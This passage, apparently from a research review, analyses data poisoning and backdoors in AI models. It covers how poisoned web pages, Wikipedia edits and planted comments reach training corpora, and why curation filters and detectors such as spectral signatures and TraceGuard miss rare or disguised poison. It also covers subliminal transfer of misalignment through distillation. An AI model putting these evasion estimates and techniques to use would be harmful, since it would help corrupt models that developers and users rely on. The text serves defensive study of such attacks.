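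These results conflict with those for agents less directly than they seem to. Graf and colleagues measured the preference before fine-tuning, so they know how much of it each model lost. Hu and colleagues had no reliable baseline, because their models couldn't act as agents before fine-tuning. Their larger models may have kept more of the backdoor, or they may have learned a stronger backdoor in pretraining and then lost at least as large a fraction of it as the smaller models did.

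The planted behaviours also differed. The preference had no trigger, and the test compared the probabilities the model assigned to two ready-made answers, so a modest change in the model's general style of answering could shift the result. The agent's backdoor depended on a trigger that clean training hardly covered, and it counted as successful only if the agent wrote out a particular command. But the missing trigger can't be the whole explanation, since the triggerless preferences planted by Zhang and colleagues survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

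The variety of the poisoned texts may also affect whether a backdoor survives later training. Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short texts, while Hu and colleagues generated documents across thousands of topics. A model trained on a behaviour in many settings may store it in a way that is harder to overwrite. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the number of distinct texts while keeping the total amount of poison the same.

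Other comparisons of model size are inconclusive. The results from Zhan and colleagues rise from 3 to 7 billion parameters, then fall at 30 billion. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that, after two further rounds of fine-tuning, one simple backdoor persisted at 91% in a 0.5-billion-parameter model but only 4% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. However, those backdoors were planted through fine-tuning, and a related one had been harder to plant in the larger model.

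A larger model could make an attack with a fixed number of poisoned documents either easier or harder. Larger models seem to learn more from each poisoned document, but if they also lose more of what they learned in post-training, the number of documents needed to backdoor a finished assistant could grow with model size, even though the number needed for a pretrained model doesn't. Testing this would require training models of several sizes on the same number of poisoned documents, with more clean data for larger models, and measuring the same backdoor before and after post-training.

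## Measurements of what reaches and survives web-data curation

In the pretraining experiments, researchers put poisoned documents straight into the training set, which an attacker on the web can't do. For a poisoned page to get in, a crawler has to visit it, text-extraction software has to keep the poisoned part, and the page has to pass filters that discard most of the web. If one attempt in a thousand gets through, planting 250 documents takes about 250,000 attempts.

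### From a web page to a training corpus

A crawler is a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Many developers rely on Common Crawl, a public archive of such pages. Its crawler saves each page as the website first sends it, without running the scripts that a browser would run. Another program then extracts only the text it recognises as main content, leaving out code and menus.

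Curation filters discard most of what remains. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied the filters behind the open dataset DCLM-Baseline to a random sample of Common Crawl. The first three rows of the table show how much text each filter kept when used alone.

| Filter | What it measures | Text remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Language | How likely the text is to be English | 28.2% |
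| Repetition | How much of a document repeats itself | 45.3% |
| Common words | Whether words such as "the" and "of" occur at least twice | 50.4% |
| These three and similar rules together | Mostly the surface form of the text | 13% |
| The same rules, then deduplication and a quality classifier | Also whether documents copy each other, and whether they resemble text the developers consider good | 2.1% |

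Deduplication can be exact or approximate. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes exact deduplication of a recent language model's training data. Software computed a hash, a short code that is the same for identical texts, from each document and dropped the duplicates, which left 97 billion documents. Approximate methods also catch copies with small changes. Some developers then use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose.

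None of these steps measures the writer's intent or whether a statement is true. A rule that counts common words gives the same result for an honest product review and a planted one. Quality classifiers learn from examples, often encyclopedia articles or educational pages, so they favour similar text. Mohri and colleagues note that false text that looks just like high-quality data could harm a model, though they didn't find large amounts of it in Common Crawl.

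Developers also have reasons to filter less. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the usual heuristic rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the text on web pages about science, code and mathematics, or about 1.8 trillion tokens. The model's developers wrote separate rules for each kind of page instead. Mohri and colleagues found that larger models trained for long enough did better on unfiltered web text than on any of five filtered versions. They predict that the same could happen for the whole of Common Crawl at around 10^30 computing operations, far more than developers use today.

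The larger models were also robust to random strings and documents with shuffled words. But this is weak evidence that they would resist backdoors, because Mohri and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted ordinary text.

### Changing pages that a dataset already includes

Carlini and colleagues were the first to show that an outsider could reliably alter web-scale datasets, by buying expired domains or by editing Wikipedia articles just before they were copied. They used Wikipedia's public edit history to estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia, excluding edits that would come too late or be reverted before the copy. They worked out from the history when the copying program had reached each article, which let them predict its next visit to within about 30 minutes in most cases. Allowing for errors in this reconstruction, an attacker could time an edit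 to within about an hour of the copy, and volunteers took longer than an hour to undo about 32% of the edits they reverted.

The researchers didn't edit anything, so the estimate leaves out Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive users. They expect these measures to keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. But the estimate could also be too low, because it assumes only one attempt per article. Most of the other languages they examined were more exposed than English, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict.

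Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training data for one version of OLMo, but Graf and colleagues put it at only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer corpus from the same developers. Altering 6.5% of Wikipedia would poison about 0.004% of Dolma 3. Because English Wikipedia has more than six million articles, that is still around 400,000 documents, far more than the 250 that planted the gibberish backdoor. Wikipedia's smaller share would make the newer corpus much safer from this route only if attacks needed a fixed share of the data.

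To test how little of an image dataset an attacker would need to change, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified the targeted image 60% of the time.

They proposed a different safeguard for each attack. The publisher of an image list can add a hash of every image, so that download software rejects any file that has changed. The software would also reject images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours. If volunteers found a malicious edit within the average 2.5 hours, this would protect about 90% of articles from an edit made at a random time. Wikipedia could also hold each copy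 for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime.

Six of the ten datasets in the original study have since added hashes, and the most popular download tool can now check them. Three large datasets released after the warning had no hashes. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness in its copying schedule.

A hash proves only that a file hasn't changed since the publisher first saw it. It doesn't help if the page was already poisoned then, and most of the web has no earlier copy that anyone has reason to trust.

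### An estimate for public comments

Graf and colleagues considered an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites without knowing which pages a developer will use. They split the chance of success into three parts:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

For the first part, they scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. For the second, they took saved copies of such pages, replaced real comments with short planted texts, and ran the extraction software. The planted text survived 71.9% of the time. They then applied the filters used for Dolma 3. Heuristic rules kept 28.8% of the pages, the English filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left, or 5.5% overall. (Deduplication made no difference.)

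Multiplying the three parts gives about 0.13%, or roughly one page in 750. At that rate, getting 250 poisoned documents into the corpus would take about 190,000 attempts.

Most of the losses had little to do with the planted text. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more than the 5.5% for pages with planted ones. The filters judge a whole page, so whether a short comment survives depends mostly on the article above it. This may also explain why survival didn't significantly improve when a language model revised the planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters.

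Graf and colleagues simulated the injections, posting comments only on their own test sites, so their estimate doesn't account for spam filters, moderators or comments that disappear before the next crawl. In their breakdown of pages with comments, only about 23% had a form that didn't require an account. Counting only those pages would lower the estimate to 0.03% and raise the number of attempts to about 820,000.

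The figure of 190,000 overstates the work in one respect, because it includes pages without comments, which an attacker could skip. About 4% of pages with comments would carry a planted comment into the corpus, so getting 250 documents in would take around 6,300 comments that stayed online.

It's also unclear whether 250 is the right target. The documents in the gibberish experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. So 250 comments would contain about 3% as much poisoned text as 250 of those documents. Nobody has tested how many comments this short it would take to plant a backdoor, and the preferences that Graf and colleagues planted with short texts mostly faded after fine-tuning. The filtering figures also come from a single pipeline, and undisclosed company pipelines may remove more or less.

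### Advertisements and rewriting

Online advertising also lets outsiders put text on many websites at once, but Graf and colleagues found that this text doesn't reach the training data. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages from Common Crawl, and none contained a text advertisement. Almost all were empty, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts. When the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in a browser, most slots filled, but usually inside a separate frame that text extraction couldn't read. A few contained readable text, but no advertiser had written it.

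They also tested rewriting by planting four kinds of poison in pages that had passed every filter, then asking GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to paraphrase the pages in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | What had to survive | Documents in which it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repetition of the prompt after a trigger | The repeated text | 1.0% |
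| Harmful answers after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% |
| The same harmful answers | Content of the answer | 70.0% |
| Claims that one product or company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing keeps a text's meaning but discards odd strings of characters, so it removes most of what these backdoors depend on. A harmful answer without its trigger is still unwelcome training data, but it can't plant the backdoor. Paraphrasing may protect less well against triggers made of ordinary words, and it doesn't protect a model if the developer also trains it on the original pages. Planted claims do harm through their meaning, which paraphrasing keeps, and about two-thirds of them survived.

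### Poisoned and clean text in the same filters

The estimate for comments shows how much poison is lost, but not whether filters remove it more readily than clean text. To test this, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, took three published sets of poison that other researchers had shown to work on models, and paired each poisoned example with its clean original. The sets contained film reviews meant to plant a backdoor in a classifier, code, and harmful answers that followed a trigger. They ran both versions through copies of public curation pipelines and through a series of individual filters.

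The survival rates of poisoned and clean versions differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and in the pair with the largest gap, the poisoned version survived more often. One reason is that some heuristic rules remove very short documents, and the poison in the third set had replaced brief refusals with longer, fluent answers. The rare trigger word in the film reviews lowered survival by 3.4 points, but only under a perplexity filter, which the public pipelines omit.

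These examples weren't web pages and weren't designed for pretraining, so their absolute survival rates are weak evidence about a real attack. But the comparison suggests that these filters remove poisoned and clean text at about the same rate. A filter that keeps 5% of each cuts the number of poisoned examples to a twentieth and leaves their share of the data unchanged. This is a real obstacle to an attack that depends on the number of poisoned examples, but the attacker can overcome it by planting 20 times as many.

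The clearest evidence that the filters respond strongly to form came from a test with meaningless text. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues built an imitation of a crawler tarpit, a website that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. The pipeline for FineWeb, a widely used open dataset, kept 91.9% of the imitation's pages. When the researchers removed the punctuation from the ends of paragraphs, the pipeline kept 16.4%.

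### Poison Fountain

Some people already try to poison training data as a protest. The best-known project is Poison Fountain, a web service that appeared around the start of 2026. Participating website owners forward crawlers' requests to it, and it returns newly generated text or code full of deliberate errors. Its stated aim is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). Its organisers told *The Register*, a technology news site, that some of them work for major American AI companies. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, reports that five people were involved and that they drew largely on Anthropic's finding about small numbers of malicious documents.

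Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 of the service's responses in August 2026 and checked 322 by hand. About 68% contained at least one defect, such as a false fact, broken logic or a call to a function that doesn't exist. The researchers then ran the text through three public pipelines, alongside unfiltered web pages and genuine technical documentation.

| Text | Kept by FineWeb | Kept by C4 | Kept by DCLM |
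|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered web pages, all languages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain seems to survive the first two pipelines more often than ordinary pages do, but this is partly because all three pipelines remove non-English pages. Among web pages that passed the language filter, FineWeb kept 33.2% and C4 kept 46.8%.

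Most of Poison Fountain's text imitates technical documentation. A single rule, which requires most words to contain a letter, accounted for 97.2% of the removals. It removed genuine documentation at an even higher rate, so symbols and numbers triggered it, not the errors. Developers who relax such rules to keep more technical pages, as the Beam model's developers did, would probably also let in more of Poison Fountain.

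The quality classifier was worse than the rules at filtering out Poison Fountain text. On its own, DCLM's classifier accepted 42.6% of that text and only 11.2% of ordinary English web pages. The full DCLM pipeline kept 0.1% of the Poison Fountain text because its earlier rules removed nearly all of it before the classifier ran.

Code passed filtering most easily. The StarCoder2 code pipeline kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files. Of the hand-checked files, 66.5% had defects before filtering and 65.2% had them afterwards. However, StarCoder2 takes its data from shared code repositories, so someone would first have to upload the files there.

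### What has turned up in real datasets

Common Crawl had saved 14 pages from Poison Fountain between January and June 2026, all from the developer's own address. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also looked up another website that used the service and found no record of it in the archive. The service writes a new page for each request, so all 14 pages were different. Deduplication therefore wouldn't remove any of them, and nobody can trace the poison by searching for a known passage.

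The released FineWeb dataset ends in June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, but a scan of more than 443 million of its documents found one page generated by Nepenthes, a crawler tarpit released in January 2025. The language filter had rated the page's nonsense text as English with 98.5% confidence. These searches covered only addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit, and AI companies don't publish what their own crawlers collect, so the true numbers could be higher.

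It isn't known whether Poison Fountain has affected any real model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues didn't train models on its output, and there are good reasons to expect little effect at this scale. Poison Fountain has no trigger, unlike the poison in the gibberish experiments, and each defect the researchers confirmed by hand occurred only once in the 2,000 responses, so a model has no consistent behaviour to learn from them. The project aims to cause general damage, which shrank as the poison share fell in the experiments by Halder and colleagues. The finding that inspired the project therefore doesn't show that a few hundred of its pages would do any harm.

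News reports of successful poisoning can describe manipulated search summaries rather than poisoned training data. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group once got the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Such summaries usually draw on pages that the software looks up when someone asks a question, so a false post can appear in one within hours without ever becoming training data.

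## Statistical checks and why rare poison falls below their sensitivity

Existing curation filters screen text for form and quality, and they treat poisoned and clean examples much alike. Statistical checks are meant to detect the poison itself, by measuring features of each example and flagging those that are unusual for the dataset. Researchers developed most of the well-known checks for classifiers and tested them on data in which several percent of the examples were poisoned.

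Pretraining poison can be far rarer than that. Suppose a developer has 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. That is 260 billion tokens, the amount used to train the largest model in the gibberish experiments. If an attacker has planted 250 poisoned documents, about one document in a million is poisoned.

### Reading a random sample

The simplest check is to read some documents chosen at random. If a fraction ε of the documents is poisoned, the chance that a sample of *m* documents contains at least one of them is

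1 − (1 − ε)^*m*

A random sample of 10,000 documents would then have just under a 1% chance of containing a poisoned one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3.1 million documents, which would take one person almost 20 years to read at 300 tokens a minute without stopping. The reader would also have to recognise the poison on sight.

An audit has to find at least one of the 250 documents, but that one might reveal the trigger, and software could then search the rest of the data for it. Souly and colleagues count this as a general advantage for defenders, because the attacker has to choose the poison first and the defender can then adapt the inspection.

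### Scoring every document

Software can examine all 260 million documents. A basic outlier score turns each document into a list of numbers and measures how far it lies from the average. Another score measures each document's distance to the most similar documents, assuming that poisoned documents have few close neighbours. But if this score uses the ten nearest neighbours and the 250 poisoned documents resemble one another, each has enough close neighbours to look ordinary.

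Other checks use perplexity. The best known is ONION, which Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) designed to find trigger words in text. It deletes each word in turn and asks a language model how much more predictable the text becomes:

suspicion score of a word = perplexity of the full text − perplexity without the word

A strange string in the middle of a normal sentence gets a high score, and ONION removes it. Qi and colleagues meant it mainly for text that users send to a finished model, but a developer could run the same test on training data. ONION judges each text separately, so its recall (the fraction of poisoned examples that a check catches) is the same whether an odd trigger occurs in one document in a million or one in ten. It is unlikely to catch a trigger made of ordinary words in a sensible order.

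When poison is rare, false alarms can far outnumber real detections. Web text is full of misspellings, product codes, foreign names and scraps of code, and many of these look as odd as a trigger. Suppose a check catches every poisoned document but wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones, a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags the 250 poisoned documents along with 2.6 million clean ones, so only about one flagged document in 10,400 is poisoned. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in a million.

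Such a check would still make an audit much easier. Reading 10,000 of the flagged documents would give an auditor a 62% chance of encountering a poisoned one, compared with 1% before. Reaching 95% would take about 31,000 documents, or 1,700 hours of reading, which a small team could manage. These figures assume that the check flags every poisoned document and that readers recognize the poison.

### Looking for a group

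Two checks from 2018 look for poisoned examples as a group, using a model already trained on the suspect data. Each layer of a neural network turns an input into a list of numbers, called activations. In the later layers, these reflect the features the network uses to produce its answer.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a road-sign classifier with a backdoor. The classifier labels both a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker as speed-limit signs. Its activations differ between the two because it recognises a speed-limit sign in the first case and a stop sign and a sticker in the second.

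Their method, activation clustering, takes all the examples with a given label, compresses their activations to ten numbers each, and divides them into two groups with an algorithm called k-means. This algorithm always returns two groups, whether or not there is any poison, so the developer then has to decide if one of them is suspicious. Chen and colleagues suggest three ways to do this:

- Train a new model without one of the groups and see how it labels the examples left out. If it gives most of them a different label, they are probably poisoned.
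- Compare the sizes of the groups. Clean classes split fairly evenly, with 70% to 30% the most lopsided result, while poisoned classes split into a large clean group and a small poisoned one.
- Calculate how well separated the groups are. This was less reliable, because two poisoned classes scored 0.09 and 0.10 while some clean ones scored 0.11.

The clustering was almost perfect on handwritten digits, road signs and film reviews. In these tests, poison made up between 10% and 33% of the class. For the road signs, Chen and colleagues couldn't plant a backdoor with 10% or less of the class poisoned, so they had to use more.

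Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, developed a similar check that doesn't need to form clusters. It also starts with a trained model and examines one label at a time. It subtracts the average from the examples' activations, then uses singular value decomposition to find the direction in which they vary most. Each example's outlier score is the square of its distance from the average along that direction. If the poisoned group lies far enough from the clean one, the gap between them creates most of the variation, and the poisoned examples get the highest scores. The developer removes the highest-scoring examples and trains a new model from scratch.

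Tran and colleagues tested this check on CIFAR-10, a dataset with 5,000 small images in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class, which they call 5% or 10%. In most runs, the check left only a few poisoned images, often none, and the retrained models were almost free of the backdoor. The check failed on the raw images, and simpler scores based on the activations, such as the length of each image's activation vector, separated poisoned images from clean ones poorly.

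The smaller of these attacks used 250 poisoned images, the same as the number of poisoned documents. The check found them in a class of 5,000 images, where their share was about 50,000 times larger than that of 250 documents among 260 million.

Guo and colleagues distinguish the poison share of a whole dataset from the share within one class. In Tran and colleagues' smaller attack, poison makes up 0.5% of the dataset but 5% of one class, and only the second figure matters for a check that examines one class at a time. Web documents have no class labels, but a developer could group them by topic or source instead. If all 250 poisoned documents were in a group of 10,000, they would make up 2.5% of it. Poisoned documents spread over many topics and websites wouldn't be concentrated this way.

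Both checks also need a model that has already learned the backdoor, so a developer would have to pretrain a model, inspect the data and then pretrain again. Using a smaller model for the inspection would take less compute, but small models are often worse at learning backdoors, and the poison may not stand out in their activations.

### How far away a rare group has to be

A short calculation shows why the spectral check misses rare poison. Suppose the clean documents have a mean of 0 and a variance of σ² along some direction. (The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, σ, is the standard deviation.) A fraction ε of the documents is poisoned, and these have the same variance but a mean of Δ.

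The poison moves the overall average to εΔ. The clean group's average is now εΔ away from it, and the poisoned group's average is (1 − ε)Δ away. The gap between the groups therefore adds this much to the variance:

(1 − ε)(εΔ)² + ε((1 − ε)Δ)² = ε(1 − ε)Δ²

When ε is small, this is about εΔ². The spectral check looks for the direction with the most variance, so the poison has to compete with the ordinary variation in the clean data. Its contribution equals σ² when

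Δ = σ/√ε

At one in a million, the poisoned group has to be 1,000 standard deviations away.

Tran and colleagues prove that their check works when Δ² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is now an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. Some cut-off along the direction of greatest variance then catches all but a fraction ε of the poison and wrongly flags less than a fraction ε of the clean data. The table compares the two distances.

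| Poison share | Distance at which poison matches the background | Distance at which the proof guarantees detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2 standard deviations | 7.7 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 11 |
| 1% | 10 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 32 | 77 |
| 250 documents in 260 million | 1,020 | 2,500 |

The last column gives the distance at which the check is guaranteed to work, but it can also work at shorter distances. Tran and colleagues published enough figures to roughly estimate the real distances in two of their attacks. With 500 poisoned images in the class, the poison lay about 4 standard deviations from the clean images in one attack and 5.6 in the other. Both distances are greater than the 3.2 in the table but less than the guaranteed distance. A group 5.6 standard deviations away that made up one in a million documents would raise the variance by only 0.003%.

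Activation clustering runs into nearly the same limit. K-means groups examples to minimize their average squared distance from their own group's mean. Splitting a bell curve down the middle reduces that average by 0.64σ², while separating the poison reduces it by about εΔ². Separating the poison is therefore the better split only if the poison is more than about 0.8σ/√ε away. That is 2.5 standard deviations at a 10% share but more than 800 for the 250 documents. If the poison is closer, the algorithm will usually split the clean data in two instead.

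These limits come from how the checks search, so a different search could do better. If the clean data followed a bell curve and the developer already knew which direction to look in, only about 75 of the 260 million clean documents would lie more than 5 standard deviations out on the poisoned side. A poisoned group centred at 6 standard deviations would be easy to spot. But the developer doesn't know the direction, and real data usually has far more extreme values than a bell curve.

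Rescaling the data to vary equally in every direction would also help. For normally distributed data with 4,000 features, the limit for a spectral check would then be about 64 standard deviations, according to a standard result about random matrices. That is much less than 1,000 but still more than ten times the distances in the image experiments.

### Throwing away everything that looks suspicious

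A developer may not care that almost all of the flagged documents are clean. Curation pipelines already discard most of the web, so losing another 1% matters little. If the developer deletes all 2.6 million flagged documents without reading them, recall is much more important than precision, the fraction of flagged documents that are poisoned.

This is a good reply, and it also lowers the recall a check needs. In the gibberish experiments, 250 poisoned documents planted the backdoor but 100 did not. If missing 100 is harmless, a check has to catch only 150 of the 250, a recall of 60%.

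The attacker can respond by planting more documents. To leave at most 100 of *P* planted documents in the dataset, the check needs a recall of at least 1 − 100/*P*.

| Documents planted | Share of 260 million | Recall needed |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0001% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.0004% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.004% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 0.04% | 99.9% |

Planting 10,000 documents makes the group only slightly easier to detect. In the spectral check, the distance at which it matches the background falls from 1,020 standard deviations to about 160. Planting that many also takes the attacker more work. If one comment in 750 reaches the training data, as Graf and colleagues estimated, placing 10,000 would take about 7.5 million attempts.

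Planting more documents to offset a check is practical only because the attack needs a near-constant number of them. A check with 99% recall misses 1 in 100 poisoned documents, so the attacker must plant 100 times as many. An attack that needs 250 documents would then require 25,000, or about 0.01% of the data. An attack that needs 0.1% of the data would require 26 million, or a tenth of the dataset.

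The figure of 100 harmless surviving samples applies to one backdoor, and the poison a check misses may not be typical of the rest. In one of Tran and colleagues' runs, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained after the check, yet the attack success rate fell from 74% to 2% after retraining. In a more recent experiment, however, an attack kept nearly all its strength after a check removed most of the poison.

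### TraceGuard

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report that experiment in *TraceGuard*, which introduces one of the strongest recent checks for datasets of images paired with text. They reason that poisoned examples, however normal each one looks, must together push the model toward the same behaviour, and that this may leave traces across the dataset. TraceGuard looks for these traces with existing models, so the developer doesn't have to train on the suspect data first.

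TraceGuard measures six features. Several compare an example's neighbours among images with its neighbours among texts. If a picture resembles photos of dogs but its caption resembles captions about cars, the two sets of neighbours don't match. Another feature records how often phrases from the text occur in the whole dataset, and another tests whether deleting a phrase would make the text fit the image's neighbours better. TraceGuard then ranks all examples in several ways by these features, finds those near the top of more than one ranking, and uses the pattern to set how many to remove.

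Across 19 attacks, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The next best filter removed an average of 46.9% of the poisoned examples and 23.0% of the clean ones. For 13 of the 19 attacks, the success measure was at most 1% after training on the filtered data.

If this recall carried over to the 260 million documents, about 4 of the 250 poisoned documents would remain. With 10,000 planted documents, 160 would remain, which is between the count at which the attack failed and the count at which it worked in the gibberish experiments. An attacker would need to plant about 15,600 to have 250 left. The developer would lose about 14 million clean documents.

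There is little reason to assume it would carry over to the example. Li and colleagues took their poison shares from the original work on each attack and don't list them together, but the removal figures for three attacks imply shares of about 0.3%, 0.6% and 5%. Even the lowest is about 3,000 times the share in the example.

TraceGuard was also tested on an attack called BadCLIP++ at four shares of poison between zero and 5%. It caught none of the poison at any of them, although it removed 10% of the data each time. In the main test, it had caught all of the poison from the same attack at a share of about 0.3%. The two tests used different clean and poisoned examples, so the result seems to depend heavily on what else is in the dataset. Recall for BadCLIP++ also depended on the model that supplied the features. It was 100% with one version of CLIP and 1% with another.

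TraceGuard caught 91% of the poison from ToxicTextCLIP, the attack that kept its strength, but the 9% it missed was enough to keep the attack almost as effective. In a follow-up test, the attack succeeded 81% of the time with no defence, 79% after the researchers removed only the poisoned examples that TraceGuard had caught, and 1.6% after they removed all the poison.

A flag from TraceGuard is also weak evidence that a dataset contains poison. TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the examples from clean single-source datasets, and 20% from a clean mixture of four sources. A reviewer of the spectral signatures paper for NeurIPS (2018) had raised a similar concern about that check, complaining that nobody had tested whether harmless outliers would cause false alarms.

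These losses are uneven, which complicates the argument that discarding data does little harm. In the mixture, TraceGuard removed 41% of the examples from one source and 6% from another. A web-scale check that removed data as unevenly might discard a small fraction of the whole dataset but a large part of the text in an uncommon language or on a technical subject.

### Poison that resembles clean data

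A poisoned example can escape a check because there are too few like it or because it looks like clean data. These problems have different remedies. A search in the right direction could find a rare group that stands out, but poison that blends in can escape even when there is a lot of it.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) shows that poison can go undetected even when it is common. The poisoned images in this attack carry correct labels and show no visible trigger. The researchers ran the spectral check on sets of about 800 images that included 100 poisoned ones, told it which class to examine, and let it flag 135. It found none of the poison for most pairs of classes, and almost half for only one pair. The high share of poison, roughly one in eight images, didn't help because the activations of the poisoned and clean images were hardly separated.

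An attacker who knows the check can aim for this kind of resemblance. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) used optimisation to search for the poisoned examples that would most damage a classifier while still satisfying a developer's rules for removing outliers. These rules included checks based on distance to the nearest neighbours, training loss, and singular value decomposition.

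The attacks evaded the checks partly by placing poisoned examples close together, so that each had near neighbours. A large enough cluster also shifts a check's estimate of what is normal. With 3% of the data poisoned, a spam filter's error rate rose from 3% to 24%, and a film review classifier's rose from 12% to 29%. Earlier attacks that did not account for the checks failed against them.

Koh and colleagues aimed to reduce the models' overall accuracy, so their results don't show how few examples a hidden backdoor would need. Poison that made up one millionth of a dataset could hardly shift the overall average, though it could still form a small separate cluster. Their lasting point is that passing a fixed set of rules doesn't make data safe, because an attacker can design poison to satisfy them.

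Disguising poison to evade a check can weaken the attack, but it doesn't always. Li and colleagues tested attackers who knew how TraceGuard worked. For BadCLIP++, changing both the images and the wording could cut TraceGuard's recall from 100% to 1%, but the attack's success rate without a defence then fell from 87% to 8%. An attack on image search was no weaker on average when its poison used two different wordings. TraceGuard's recall fell from 100% to 13%, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%, though results for this attack varied a lot between training runs.

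Even if a developer could measure every pattern in the data, they could not identify a backdoor from those measurements alone. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that without further assumptions about the data, nobody can tell a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature.

Suppose a dataset contains 250 reviews that mention a certain hotel, and all of them are positive. An attacker may have written them to make a model approve of anything that mentions the hotel, or guests may have liked the hotel. If the reviews are word for word the same in both cases, the two datasets are identical, so any test that uses only the data must return the same result for both and be wrong about one of them. This would be just as true with a million reviews, so it doesn't depend on the poison being rare.

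Models trained on clean data learn features that behave like backdoors. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a search for patterns that act as triggers in models nobody had poisoned. When the researchers ran activation clustering on clean image sets and on sets that also contained images with these patterns, the scores overlapped, and some clean sets looked more suspicious than sets with the patterns.

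So to work, a check must assume something about how poison differs from natural data. Activation clustering and spectral signatures assume that poisoned examples form a separate group in the model's activations. TraceGuard assumes that the combined influence of poisoned examples shows up in the relations between images and texts, though Li and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't guarantee this.

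Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding a training example with that feature changes the model's outputs on other examples with it. This could work better on rare poison than a spectral check, because a rare feature can still be strong. However, estimating strength requires training many models on different random subsets of the data, which is practical for small image classifiers but takes far too much compute for a large language model.

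## Experiments with poison that looks normal one example at a time

A reviewer who found a document in which gibberish follows an odd string could reject it without looking at any others. Other poison consists of examples that a careful reader would accept individually, because the unusual pattern appears only in the set as a whole.

Suppose an honest writer would use a certain phrase in 5% of replies to ordinary requests, and the attacker's writer uses it in 6%. A single reply with the phrase is only 1.2 times as likely to come from the attacker as from the honest writer, which is too weak a reason to reject it. But in 52,000 replies, the honest writer would use the phrase about 2,600 times and the attacker's writer about 3,120 times. Chance would rarely move the honest writer's count by more than 150, so anyone who knew the honest rate and counted this phrase would notice the excess. If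 only 1% of the replies came from the attacker, the phrase would appear about five extra times, too few to distinguish from chance.

Training adds up small adjustments from every example, so a model can also pick up a pattern that no single reply reveals.

### A preference for owls in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated an extreme case in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which studied distillation, where one model (the student) trains on text written by another (the teacher). In the example from Anthropic's summary of the work, a teacher that prefers owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student trained on them comes to prefer owls too. Misalignment, a broad tendency toward harmful behaviour, can spread the same way through data that looks completely benign. The effect occurs only when teacher and student share a base model.

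A short calculation suggests why a shared base matters. Suppose both models start with the same parameters, and the teacher's preference comes from a small shift Δ in them. For small shifts, the teacher's outputs on any text differ from the student's by *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* records how much each output changes with each parameter. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's shift is

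Δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖²

which can't be negative. So a small step toward imitating the teacher never moves the student away from the teacher's shift, even if the text is only numbers. A student with different starting parameters has a different *J*, and the guarantee disappears.

The calculation assumes that the student sees the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* points out that the trait's transfer is more surprising when the student sees only the tokens the teacher picked. Those tokens are a noisy sample of the probabilities, so one list of numbers contains very little information about the teacher, and the student needs many lists.

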